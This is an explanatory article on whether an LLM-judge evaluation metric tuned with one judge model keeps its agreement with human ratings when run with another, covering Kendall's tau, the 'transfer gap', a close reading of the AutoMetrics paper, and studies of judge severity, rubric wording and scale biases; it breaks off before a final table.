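# Does an evaluation metric optimised with one judge model work with another? Swapping the model versus reoptimising the metric

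## What does it mean to optimise a metric with one judge model and run it with another?

An LLM judge, or judge model, is a large language model (LLM) used to grade text. It receives the text, a description of what counts as good, and an instruction to reply with a score or to pick the better of two texts. Developers use LLM judges to test chatbots, summarisers and other systems whose output has no single right answer. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, notes that they are cheaper and faster than human graders.

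*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) traces a reported score to the judge model, the prompt, the decoding settings (which govern how the model picks its words), the parser that extracts a score from the reply, and any rule that combines several verdicts. Together, these make up the metric. In many recent cases, a language model also helps build the metric by proposing the criteria and writing the prompts. A program then tunes the metric until its scores follow human ratings.

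When a new model comes out, the owner of a metric optimised with an older judge model has to decide whether to switch to the new one. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoMetrics* that metrics built with one model do worse when another runs them, and they advise rebuilding the metric. To test that advice, we first need to define "worse", because it could refer to at least two comparisons.

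### Human agreement

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, for example, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo write search-friendly descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the authors then judged 51 of the descriptions good and 49 bad. The bad ones usually included material from bad reviews or were too long. A metric for this task gives each description a numerical score, which should be higher for the 51 good descriptions than for the other 49.

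A judge model can give the same score every time and still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a panel of human raters. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a survey of 3,334 papers on text generation, found moderately high correlations between LLM judges and people on overall quality, but on narrower criteria such as fluency and coherence, the median correlation was near or below 0.4. Of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge, only 254 explicitly checked it against human judgments.

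Human agreement means how closely a metric's scores match human ratings on outputs that nobody used to build the metric. The outputs must be new because a metric with many adjustable parts can match the ratings it was tuned on partly by luck. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLJ Cards* that correlation with a reference covers only one aspect of validity and omits, for example, the consequences of acting on the scores. Human agreement is still a sensible way to measure the effect of changing the judge, provided the ratings stay the same when the model changes. However, the developers whom Shankar and colleagues observed revised their criteria as they graded more outputs, and some changed earlier grades. A fair comparison of two metrics therefore uses the same set of ratings for both.

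### Kendall's tau, by hand

A common measure of human agreement is Kendall's tau. It ignores the size of the scores and looks only at order. Take every possible pair of outputs and ask whether the metric puts the two in the same order as the human raters do. With C pairs in the same order, D pairs in the opposite order and n outputs,

tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

The denominator is the number of pairs. Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

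Here are four invented product descriptions, with a human rating from 1 to 5 and a score from some metric:

| Description | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 5 | 4.1 |
| Lamp | 4 | 4.6 |
| Backpack | 2 | 1.8 |
| Headphones | 1 | 2.9 |

Four outputs make six pairs. People and the metric both rank the kettle and the lamp above the backpack and the headphones, which gives C = 4. They rank the kettle and the lamp in opposite orders, and also the backpack and the headphones, so D = 2. Tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.33 means that the metric orders about two pairs in three as people do.

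Thumbs-up ratings produce many ties, because any two descriptions with the same rating tie, and a tied pair counts neither for nor against the metric. Among the 100 Amazon descriptions, only 51 × 49 = 2,499 of the 4,950 pairs contain one good and one bad description, so even a perfect metric could not exceed 0.50 on the formula above. A corrected version, tau-b, divides by the square root of (pairs untied in the human ratings × pairs untied in the metric's scores). This raises the maximum to 0.71 for a metric that never gives two outputs the same score. A tau of 0.3 on such data is therefore stronger than it looks, and values from different data sets or different versions of tau are not directly comparable.

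### What optimising changes

The simplest metric for the product descriptions is a single question, such as "Is this response good (1) or bad (0)?", which Ryan and colleagues use as their untuned baseline. Optimising replaces that question with something more elaborate, and their procedure shows the four things that can change.

To find the criteria, the program shows a model some descriptions that people liked and some that they disliked, and asks what sets the two groups apart. Each answer (say, "stays positive about the product") becomes a criterion with its own score from 1 to 5. For some criteria, the model also writes a rubric describing what each score means. A prompt optimiser, which searches for the instructions and examples with which a given model performs best, also rewrites an evaluation prompt.

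The third ingredient is a set of examples for the judge's prompt. The program draws five random sets of human-rated outputs, each spread evenly from worst to best, and tries each one in the prompt. It keeps the set that brings the judge's scores closest to the human labels.

Last come the weights, which turn several scores into one. If s is the judge's score on a criterion, the program first standardises it,

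z = (s − m) / d,

where m and d are the mean and standard deviation of that criterion's scores on the rated data. The final score is a weighted sum, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, over the five most useful components by default. The method, partial least squares regression with one component, makes each weight proportional to the covariance between that component's scores and the human ratings. A criterion on which the judge's scores rise and fall with people's opinions counts for a lot, and one on which they wander counts for little.

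All these choices depend on the source judge, the model used during optimisation. It proposes the criteria, and its scores determine which examples and weights are kept.

Some metrics depend on the judge model less than others. For the Amazon descriptions, Shankar and colleagues chose four criteria: no negative reviews, no links, correct markdown formatting, and a word limit. GPT-4 wrote several candidate checks for each criterion, and their program kept the one that best matched a sample of 16 human grades. Only the check for negative reviews needed an LLM. The other three ran as ordinary code, so a new judge model would not change their results. Together, the four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions but also failed 39% of the good ones, so optimising a metric against human grades does not ensure that it agrees closely with them.

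### Swap, refit and reoptimisation

Suppose a team tuned its description metric with one model, and a successor to that model is released. The team can adopt the successor, called the target judge, at three levels.

In a *swap*, the team changes only the model. It keeps the criteria, rubrics and examples, as well as the values of m, d and w, which were estimated from the old model's scores. In a *refit*, the team keeps the prompts unchanged but has the new model score the rated descriptions. It then re-estimates the means, standard deviations, weights and any threshold that separates good from bad. In a *reoptimisation*, the team repeats the whole procedure with the new model, from the search for criteria to the final regression.

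Swapping the judge model takes little work because it needs no human ratings, but without them a drop in agreement with humans can go unnoticed. Refitting and reoptimising the metric both need human ratings that someone has kept. If the metric is one prompt that returns one score, a refit can only rescale that score, which leaves the outputs in the same order and tau unchanged. A refit can raise tau only if the metric combines several scores whose weights can be changed.

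### Two differences that look alike

A(i,j) is the human agreement of a metric optimised with judge model i and run with judge model j. A(old,old) is the agreement of the metric before the new model's release, A(old,new) is that of the swapped metric, and A(new,new) is that of the reoptimised metric.

A user who swaps the model and checks the result against human ratings sees

change after the swap = A(old,new) − A(old,old).

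The case for reoptimising rests on another difference, the transfer gap:

transfer gap = A(new,new) − A(old,new).

The change after the swap is the effect of changing the judge while keeping the metric's text and weights fixed. The transfer gap is the effect of then reoptimising the metric for the new judge. Their sum is A(new,new) − A(old,old), the total gain from moving to the new model and reoptimising for it.

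The two can easily point in different directions. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Case | A(old,old) | A(old,new) | A(new,new) | Change after the swap | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 | +0.03 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.38 | −0.06 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

In case 1, swapping the model improves the result by 0.03. A team that measured only this change would stop there, without learning that reoptimising the metric would have added another 0.05. Someone who compared only the old and reoptimised metrics on the new model might correctly report that the old one "loses" 0.05, even though no scores got worse.

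In case 2, swapping the model makes the metric worse by 0.06, and reoptimising makes it better than it was before the swap. The drop is the same in case 3, but there the new model is a poorer judge of product descriptions and a metric optimised for it does no better, so the remedy is to keep the old model. The gap can also be negative if the old model happened to produce better criteria than the new one does.

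### Why three numbers are not enough

Yang and colleagues describe a related problem, "evaluator-replacement ambiguity", in which a result moves after a change of judge and we can't tell why from accuracy alone. The transfer gap is also ambiguous. In case 1, the reoptimised metric beats the swapped one by 0.05 on the new judge. This may be because the reoptimised prompts suit that judge in particular, or because the new model writes better criteria, which would help any judge.

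The missing cell, A(new,old), separates the two explanations. It is the new metric run on the old model. If it comes to 0.35, the new metric is 0.05 better on both judges, and the match between metric and judge contributes nothing. If it comes to 0.26, the new metric is 0.04 worse than the old one on the old judge and 0.05 better on the new judge, so each judge does best with the metric made for it. One sum captures this:

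A(old,old) + A(new,new) − A(old,new) − A(new,old).

The result is 0 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. Anyone who claims that optimisation makes a metric specific to the judge model it was optimised with needs this figure. A team that is only deciding what to do next can use the transfer gap, which already gives the benefit of reoptimising.

A full test also needs the scores of the plain, unoptimised prompt on each model, A(none,old) and A(none,new). In case 1, the swapped metric reaches 0.33 and the reoptimised one 0.38, so the transfer gap is 0.05 whatever the plain prompt scores. If the plain prompt scores 0.15 on the new model, optimising for that model adds 0.23, and the swapped metric keeps 0.18 of that gain, or 78%. If the plain prompt scores 0.31, the swapped metric keeps 0.02 of a 0.07 gain. If it scores 0.36, the swapped metric does worse than the plain prompt, and the team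 would do better to drop the old optimisation even if it never reoptimises.

These cells cannot be predicted from a general ranking of models, because the ranking depends on the prompt. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, using three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales. They ranked the models by agreement with human raters in each of the twelve combinations. Five different models came first at least once on sentiment, and six did on toxicity. GLM-5.3 led in four of the toxicity designs and came ninth in two others. A prompt that suits one judge therefore may not suit another. However, nobody had optimised these prompts for any of the models, so the study does not measure a transfer gap. On sentiment, most of the judges were also so close to the human ratings that a fall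 of several places may mean little.

Differences of the size in the table are also hard to measure. With 100 untied outputs, the tau of a metric unrelated to the human ratings varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Running both metrics on the same outputs makes the comparison less uncertain, because they share some of the sampling error, but a single run on 100 outputs would seldom be enough to establish a difference of 0.03. The optimisation also involves random draws, such as the choice of examples, so two runs with the same model can produce metrics of different quality. Estimating the transfer gap therefore requires several optimisation runs for each model, because a single lucky run can be mistaken for a good match between metric and judge.

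## What did the AutoMetrics study find when it changed the model?

AutoMetrics is an open-source program that builds a metric from a task description and a small set of human ratings. Ryan and colleagues, of Stanford University and American Express, designed it for teams with fewer than 100 ratings, which can be as simple as thumbs up or down. They tested it on five tasks with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Their warning about changing the model is one sentence near the end of the paper. How useful that warning is to a team depends on how the program builds a metric and what the published results compare.

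### How AutoMetrics builds a metric

The program works in four steps: generate, retrieve, regress and report.

In the first step, a language model writes 17 candidate judges. By default, ten each score one criterion from a one-line description, five follow a rubric, one has human-rated examples in its prompt, and one has a prompt rewritten by the optimiser MIPROv2. For the Amazon product descriptions, one of the one-line criteria was "Avoidance of Weaknesses", which rewards descriptions that omit drawbacks. Under a rubric on customer reviews, descriptions with one or two specific, authentic quotations scored 5, and those with invented quotations or none scored 1.

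The retrieval step adds MetricBank, a set of 48 existing metrics from the research literature. Of these, 29 compare an output with a reference text, such as a human translation, and 19 need no reference. They range from BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a text shares with its reference, to large reward models, networks trained to predict how much people will like a response. Each candidate comes with a short document on its uses and limits. A search model compares these documents with the task description, an LLM ranks the best matches, and the program keeps 30. A task without reference texts has only 17 + 19 = 36 candidates, so this step discards only six.

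With little data, the program skips the bank because a weak metric can match a small sample by luck. In the paper, this happens with fewer than 80 training ratings. In the released package, it happens with 100 rows or fewer, according to *Automatically generate evaluators that approximate human judgements*, the package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software.

For the regression, every remaining candidate scores the rated outputs. Let X be the table of standardised scores, with one row per output and one column per candidate, and let y be the human ratings. Partial least squares with one component looks for the weights w, with squares that sum to 1, that maximise

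cov(Xw, y)².

The covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances, w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …, where cₖ is the covariance between candidate k's scores and the ratings. This sum is largest under the rule from the previous section, with each weight proportional to its candidate's covariance:

wₖ = cₖ / √(c₁² + c₂² + …).

Because the scores are standardised, the weights are also proportional to the correlations. If three candidates correlate with the ratings at 0.4, 0.3 and 0, the square root is 0.5 (in units of the ratings' standard deviation) and the weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.

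The program fits these weights twice. It first ranks all the candidates by the size of their weights and keeps the top five, then fits the five again by themselves. Each weight depends only on the candidate's own covariance, so the second fit leaves the proportions among the five unchanged. If t = Xw is the weighted sum, the program multiplies it by

β = tᵀy / tᵀt

to bring it onto the scale of the human ratings. This does not affect the order of the outputs or, therefore, tau. Finally, the program drops any LLM judge with a negative weight, because it wrote all of them to reward quality.

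Ryan and colleagues chose this method because there may be as many candidates as ratings and the candidates overlap, conditions in which ordinary regression tends to become unstable. The drawback is that two criteria that measure nearly the same thing both receive full weight. For example, one of their travel-planning metrics comes close to counting the same quality twice, because it contains both a rubric called "Cultural and Local Integration", with a weight of 0.196, and a one-line criterion called "Cultural and Local Experiences", with a weight of 0.193.

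The last step produces a report with the five components, their weights and their correlation with the human ratings, plus a warning if that correlation is not statistically significant. The finished metric is Python code that the team can run on new outputs.

### Results with two models

The five tasks differ widely in size. SimpEval has 360 simplified sentences rated from 1 to 100, and HelpSteer2 has 20,324 chatbot answers rated for helpfulness. EvalGen is the set of 100 product descriptions from Shankar and colleagues. RealHumanEval records whether programmers accepted each of 5,204 code suggestions, and CoGym has 72 travel plans that users rated from 1 to 5.

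Ryan and colleagues compared AutoMetrics with several simpler methods. One was a plain judge, which received the question or instructions that the human raters had received. Another was the single existing metric that did best on validation data. The table gives the average tau over five runs:

| Task | Best existing metric | Plain judge, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | Plain judge, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B |
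|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpEval | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.327 | 0.259 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| EvalGen | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| RealHumanEval | 0.138 | 0.069 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| CoGym | 0.074 | 0.199 | −0.034 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics had the highest average on all five tasks, but its lead over the plain judge ranged from 0.008 on HelpSteer2 to 0.120 on RealHumanEval. With GPT-4o-mini, it led on three tasks, almost tied with the best existing metric on HelpSteer2, and failed on CoGym, where the plain judge did much better. The paper's description of AutoMetrics as "consistently the best option regardless of dataset or underlying model" is therefore too strong. The paper's headline gain of 33.4% on EvalGen also does not match its table, since 0.382 is 40% higher than 0.272.

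The AutoMetrics results do not show whether metrics transfer between models, because every figure in the table is an A(i,i) in the notation of the previous section, the human agreement of a metric that runs on the model it was made for. On CoGym, the metric built and run with GPT-4o-mini scored −0.034, and the one built and run with Qwen3-32B scored 0.365. The difference of 0.399 is the total gain from moving to Qwen3-32B and reoptimising. If the GPT-4o-mini metric had scored 0.36 when run on Qwen3-32B, nearly all of the gain would come from the better judge, whereas if it had stayed at −0.03, nearly all would come from reoptimising. The table is consistent with both possibilities, as it is for the smaller differences on the other tasks.

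GPT-4o-mini may still be able to judge travel plans, despite the failure on CoGym. Its plain prompt reached 0.199, and the kinds of judge that AutoMetrics generates by default, tested separately, averaged between 0.45 and 0.51 on the validation plans. The program had only 37 rated plans for training, so it may have picked poor components by chance. The small test set may also have contributed to the failure.

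The published margins of error do not settle this, because they cover only the variation between five runs of the program and not the uncertainty from the choice of test items. For CoGym, they are ±0.17 with GPT-4o-mini and ±0.08 with Qwen3-32B. The best existing metric, for example, has a margin of ±0.00 on every task because a fixed metric gives the same tau each time it scores the same outputs, but a different sample of travel plans would give a different tau. After training, at most 35 of the 72 plans remained for testing. With 35 untied outputs, chance alone gives tau a standard deviation of about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for 100.

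Ryan and colleagues also checked whether the metrics respond to changes in quality. An LLM damaged some of the outputs and reworded others with the aim of preserving their quality. On the three tasks tested, the metrics scored the damaged version below the original in 81% to 98% of cases. A colleague who rated 150 of the sentence pairs from SimpEval preferred the original about 83% of the time, so most of the damaged versions were in fact worse. A team could repeat this test after swapping the model without collecting new ratings. However, a metric that detects deliberate damage may still rank ordinary outputs differently from people.

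### The statement about changing models

In the paper's discussion of limitations, Ryan and colleagues write that "producing metrics with one model and running them with another reduces performance". They attribute this to the generation process, which optimises a metric for a particular model. They conclude that when better models appear, it will be important to rerun AutoMetrics instead of only swapping the LLM.

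The AutoMetrics paper does not specify the models, the task or the size of the loss. Ryan and colleagues' December 2025 preprint uses the same wording, so the conference version adds nothing on this point. The appendices cover retrieval, eight ways of generating metrics, robustness and the make-up of the selected metrics, but they contain no experiment in which a finished metric is moved from one model to the other. The PyPI page for an earlier release of the software mentions scripts for the main experiments, ablations (runs with one part removed or changed), and robustness and scaling studies, but none for changing the judge. American Express' *When Human Feedback Is Scarce, How Do You Evaluate AI?* (2026), a summary for practitioners, repeats the headline results but omits the loss.

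The statement still deserves some weight because it comes from the people who built the program, who had both models running on the same tasks and had no obvious reason to invent a weakness. But the loss could have been 0.01 or 0.20, on one task or on all five. A drop of 0.05 in one or two runs could also be chance, since on EvalGen even the average over five runs had a margin of about ±0.05 with either model, and single runs vary more.

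### What "reduces performance" could mean

"Reduces" implies a comparison, but the sentence doesn't give the baseline. If a team moves its metric for product descriptions from GPT-4o-mini to Qwen3-32B, the score may fall below 0.334, the metric's score before the move, or below 0.382, the score of a metric rebuilt with Qwen3-32B.

A result below 0.334 after the swap would mean that the swap did harm, but not that reoptimising would repair it. A result below 0.382 is a positive transfer gap, which supports the advice to reoptimise even if the swap itself was an improvement.

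The distinction hardly matters on SimpEval, where the two models reached 0.321 and 0.316 with their own metrics. It matters most on CoGym. If a team kept its GPT-4o-mini metric but ran it with Qwen3-32B, any result between −0.034 and 0.365 would improve on the old result but fall short of reoptimising. In the other direction, if a metric built with Qwen3-32B dropped from 0.365 to 0.15 when GPT-4o-mini ran it, the team would do better to keep it despite the large drop, because reoptimising for GPT-4o-mini gave −0.034 on average.

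If Ryan and colleagues exchanged the models in both directions, the ambiguity matters less. Write G for GPT-4o-mini and Q for Qwen3-32B. Measured against each metric's score before the swap, the two losses add up to

[A(G,G) − A(G,Q)] + [A(Q,Q) − A(Q,G)].

Measured against the metric made for the model that now runs it, they add up to

[A(Q,Q) − A(G,Q)] + [A(G,G) − A(Q,G)].

Both sums contain the same four terms with the same signs, and they equal the figure used in the previous section to test whether a metric is specific to its judge. A loss in both directions would therefore show that the metrics suit their own models, whichever comparison the word "reduces" refers to. A team could not use that result to predict the effect of an upgrade, because an upgrade goes in only one direction.

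It is also unclear what moved from one model to the other. The software has separate settings for the model that writes the criteria and the model that judges, although the example on PyPI uses GPT-4o-mini for both. Setting GPT-4o-mini as the writer and Qwen3-32B as the judge could also be described as producing metrics with one model and running them with another. Qwen3-32B would then score the rated outputs before the regression, which would use those scores to select and weight the components. Only the wording of the criteria and rubrics would come from GPT-4o-mini, so any loss would probably come from that wording, and a refit would not repair it. If a finished metric was instead moved with its old means and weights, a refit might recover part of the loss.

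In one of the eight generation methods in the appendices, one model writes a rubric and M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained for grading, applies it. But Ryan and colleagues did not optimise a metric for M-Prometheus-14B from start to finish, so this experiment does not measure a transfer gap.

### How much of a metric depends on the judge

Changing the judge affects only the parts of a metric that the judge runs. Ryan and colleagues counted the components that AutoMetrics selected in its 25 main runs with Qwen3-32B (five runs per task). Each run selected five components, for a total of 125. AutoMetrics had generated 103 of them: 67 single-criterion judges, 16 with rubrics, 10 with examples and 10 with prompts from MIPROv2. The other 22 came from MetricBank and consisted of 20 reward models and two instances of ParaScoreFree, which gives paraphrases higher scores for keeping the meaning but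 changing the words.

The reward models and ParaScoreFree use their own networks, so their scores stay the same when the judge model changes. They make up 18% of the selected components, though the share varies greatly by task. In the paper's example metrics, two reward models account for 42% of the total weight on HelpSteer2 and 46% on RealHumanEval, and ParaScoreFree accounts for 19% on SimpEval. The examples for EvalGen and CoGym consist entirely of LLM judges, so swapping the judge model can change every score in them.

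A failure to transfer would matter most on new and unusual tasks, which are the ones that AutoMetrics is meant for. On HelpSteer2, the best existing metric scores 0.327 without any LLM judge, compared with 0.342 for AutoMetrics with Qwen3-32B. A team that distrusted its swapped judges could use the existing metric instead and score only 0.015 lower. The difference would be 0.007 on RealHumanEval, but 0.189 on EvalGen and 0.291 on CoGym, where no published metric fits the task well.

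### How many human ratings the method needs

To find out how many human ratings a run of AutoMetrics needs, Ryan and colleagues varied the number of training ratings from 5 to 160 on SimpEval and from 5 to 640 on HelpSteer2 and RealHumanEval. On all three tasks, agreement with human ratings levelled off at about 80 training ratings. With fewer, agreement was lower, mostly because a regression on so few ratings varies a lot from run to run.

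Training on more than 80 ratings did not help, but agreement could still be low. In the main experiment, tau on RealHumanEval was only 0.145 with Qwen3-32B and 0.160 with GPT-4o-mini, even though thousands of ratings were available. The 80 ratings also cover only training, and comparing the swapped and reoptimised metrics requires more. EvalGen and CoGym, the tasks that depend most on LLM judges, had only 57 and 37 training ratings, so a transfer gap would be hardest to measure on them.

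Another experiment in the paper shows that the ratings should come from varied cases. Ryan and colleagues applied AutoMetrics to an AI agent that handles requests from simulated airline customers. They ran the agent eight times on each of 25 tasks, which gave 200 scored conversations but only 25 different situations. AutoMetrics selected five criteria, then removed two because their weights were negative. GEPA, another prompt optimiser, was still able to improve the agent using the remaining three, raising its success rate on 25 other tasks from 60% to 72%. With the benchmark's own pass-or-fail result as the target, GEPA reached 68%. The 4-point difference is well within the margin of error.

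Ryan and colleagues nevertheless warn that criteria learned from such narrow data can reflect chance patterns in the data set, and they recommend that an expert review the criteria. Reoptimising the metric produces new criteria, so the expert has to repeat the review each time.

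## Why would a metric lose accuracy when its judge model changes?

Ryan and colleagues attribute the loss to optimising for one model, but a metric can fit a model in several ways, which need different fixes. If the new judge only uses the 1-to-5 scale differently, re-estimating a few constants is enough. If it interprets a criterion differently, someone has to rewrite the criterion.

Most of the evidence comes from studies that gave several judges the same prompt and measured how differently they responded. The judges differed in ways that could make a metric less accurate when its judge is swapped. But these studies did not tune a metric for one judge and then run it with another, so the loss of accuracy is an inference.

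### Instructions

A prompt optimiser may keep instructions that help one model but have little to do with the task. For example, the prompt that MIPROv2 wrote for Qwen3-32B on RealHumanEval describes the judge as an expert code reviewer for critical systems such as medical devices, and warns that a single error could be catastrophic. The task doesn't require this warning, since the ratings only record whether programmers accepted a suggestion. The warning may have corrected a tendency of Qwen3-32B to be too lenient. A model that is already strict might respond by giving nearly every suggestion the same low score. This explanation is a guess about one prompt, but an older study found that different models work best with different instructions.

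Leiter and Eger (2024), in *PrExMe! Large Scale Prompt Exploration of Open Source LLMs for Machine Translation*, combined 24 task descriptions, ten output formats and three overall designs into 720 prompt templates. Some formats asked for a number and others for a verbal label, such as "catastrophic", "indifferent" or "marvelous". Some designs asked the model to reason step by step before grading. They ran every template on seven open models, which graded translations and summaries. For each model and task, they examined the 2% of templates whose grades agreed best with human ratings.

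| Model | Best templates that ask for a label | Best templates that ask for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 90.2% | under 10% |
| Tower-13B | 80.4% | 86.2% |
| Platypus2-70B | 21.7% | 23.9% |
| Orca-13B | 8% | under 10% |

Optimising with LLaMA3-70B would probably select a label format, and optimising with Orca-13B a numeric one. Leiter and Eger suggest that training data partly explains this, because Orca and Platypus2 share some training data and both do better with numbers. The best prompts also differed in tone. The most common task description was a "dire warning" among Tower's best templates (21.4%) and "emphasis" among Platypus2's (17.4%). The results for tone are less reliable, because the ranking of task descriptions changed when the rest of the prompt did. The ranking of formats was more stable, with a tau of 0.65 between plain and step-by-step prompts.

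These percentages show that prompt and model interact, but not how much the interaction affects accuracy. A format that rarely appears among a model's best templates may still be only slightly worse than the best. The models are also several generations old. The pattern extends beyond judging, however. In *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) treats it as established that prompts optimised for one model do worse on another.

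### Examples

The number of examples in an AutoMetrics prompt depends on the source judge's context length, the amount of text it can take in at once. The program keeps the set of examples that gives the smallest average distance between that judge's scores and the human ratings.

Distance depends on the level of the scores as well as their order. Suppose the source judge usually scores a point too low. The program may then keep a set of examples that raises the judge's scores by a point, even if another set would produce a better ranking. If the target judge is lenient, the same examples could push many of its scores up to 5, and the resulting ties would hide differences in quality.

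Judges differ greatly in severity, and these differences are well measured, but their effect on a swapped metric is again inferred. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference scores, and the most severe averaged 189 points below them. Every judge's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Judges that rank essays about equally well can therefore need very different corrections to their scores.

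### Rubric wording

A rubric describes each score in words, which different judge models can apply differently. In the clarity rubric that AutoMetrics wrote for SimpEval, a simplified sentence earns a 5 only if the simplification is "flawless", with "no room for improvement". One judge might almost never award that score, while another might award it to every sentence without an obvious fault.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports errors in both directions on levels with such absolute wording. One judge seldom used the top level for factuality, although human raters often chose it. In five other cases, all five judges in the study gave the top level for coherence to answers that people had placed one level lower. The researchers did not reword the levels to see whether the errors disappeared, so the wording is only a likely cause.

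Sunkavalli tested the effect of wording by giving 11 judges a paraphrased rubric. If the paraphrase affected all judges equally, their order from most lenient to most severe would stay the same. The order barely changed for Portuguese essays, with a tau of 0.89 between the two orders. For English essays, tau was only 0.56, so the new wording made some judges stricter relative to others. This is direct evidence that the effect of wording can depend on the judge, although it concerns average severity, not agreement on which essays are better.

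More specific prompts reduce the differences between judges. In *RubricEval* (2026), GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 graded the same set of answers, and the overall score ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When the judges checked one requirement at a time and reasoned before deciding, the range narrowed to 62–74%. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a method that fixes the interpretation of each criterion in advance, ties judgments to evidence in the text and aligns the scores with the human scale. The method improved agreement with human scores in most combinations of model and data set. A metric with tightly specified criteria should therefore lose less accuracy when its judge is swapped than one with loose criteria, but neither study tested this on an optimised metric.

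A criterion's wording can affect the verdict more than the text being graded. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a small classifier to predict a judge's verdicts on medical answers from the text of the criterion alone. Its accuracy, averaged over the two possible verdicts, was 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this predictability is harmless, because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others. The team therefore reversed the meaning of 1,000 criteria and had the judge grade the same answers again. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for those by LLaMA.

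The study used only one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it provides no evidence that judges differ. But it suggests that a metric could fit its source judge too closely if the optimiser keeps a criterion because its wording happens to produce useful verdicts from that judge, even though the judge hardly applies the criterion as written.

### Number scales

Judges also differ in how they use numbers. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the judge, the instructions and the graded answers the same, changed only the range of permitted scores, and then converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 100. If a judge adapted perfectly to each range, the converted scores would not change.

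With GPT-5-mini, they changed a great deal for some ranges. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which it gave in 58.5% of cases. A 7.0 converts to

(7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) × 100 = 80,

so many answers that had received full marks dropped by 20 points because the model favours round numbers.

How much scores shift when the scoring range changes depends on the judge. When the range changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus and 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. It was 25.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 21.0% for Qwen3-32B, the two models used in AutoMetrics. Few teams would choose a range like 0.74–1.48, and more ordinary ranges caused smaller shifts with GPT-5-mini. Explicitly telling the judge to give an excellent answer the maximum score also helped, though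 much more on mathematics problems than on open-ended questions, where judges have more discretion.

A related study from the same university reversed the scale, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, converted the reversed scores back and counted how often they matched the original ones. Because judges do not always repeat their own scores, the team also ran the original rubric twice. The measure of bias is

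Δ = (agreement between two identical runs) − (agreement after reversal).

On a set of news summaries, GPT-4o-mini repeated its score 90.1% of the time, but matched it only 65.2% of the time after the scale's numbers were reversed (Δ = 0.249). Qwen3.5-27B repeated its score 80.6% of the time and matched it 77.9% of the time after the reversal (Δ = 0.027). The other five judges fell in between. The choice of numbers therefore affects GPT-4o-mini's verdicts much more than Qwen3.5-27B's, even when the descriptions stay the same. Neither study shows how much agreement with humans a metric would lose from this effect if its judge were swapped.

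### Token probabilities

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Some metrics use these probabilities instead of the score that the judge writes. G-Eval, one of the methods that Ryan and colleagues tested, asks for a short rationale followed by a score from 1 to 5. It then takes the probabilities P(1) to P(5) at the position of the score, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes the expected score

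ŝ = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5).

Suppose the judge gives each of two product descriptions a 60% chance of a 4. The remaining 40% goes to a 3 for the first description and a 5 for the second. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 3.6 and 4.4. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out more generally that keeping only the most likely score discards information about the judge's uncertainty.

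The method depends on how informative the judge's probabilities are. If a new judge gives both descriptions a 4 with near certainty, their expected scores are almost equal and the extra information is lost. Models also favour certain numbers regardless of the text. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measured this bias by asking five models for random numbers, then adjusted each model's scoring probabilities to make its favourite numbers less likely.

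For summary coherence, this correction raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.316 to 0.388 for Gemma-2-9B and from 0.136 to 0.180 for Llama-3.1-8B, but left it almost unchanged at about 0.45 for Mistral-7B. For the helpfulness of chatbot answers, it improved Qwen2.5-14B's results and slightly worsened Prometheus-7B's. Since the correction changed a rank correlation, the bias must affect the order of the outputs as well as the level of the scores. A correction estimated for one model might not suit another.

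The appendix to the AutoMetrics paper contains a more direct comparison. Ryan and colleagues tested G-Eval and the simpler single-criterion judges with both of their models. Two of the rows below come from SimpDA, a set of simplified sentences with separate human ratings for fluency and for preserving the meaning. The figures are average values of tau:

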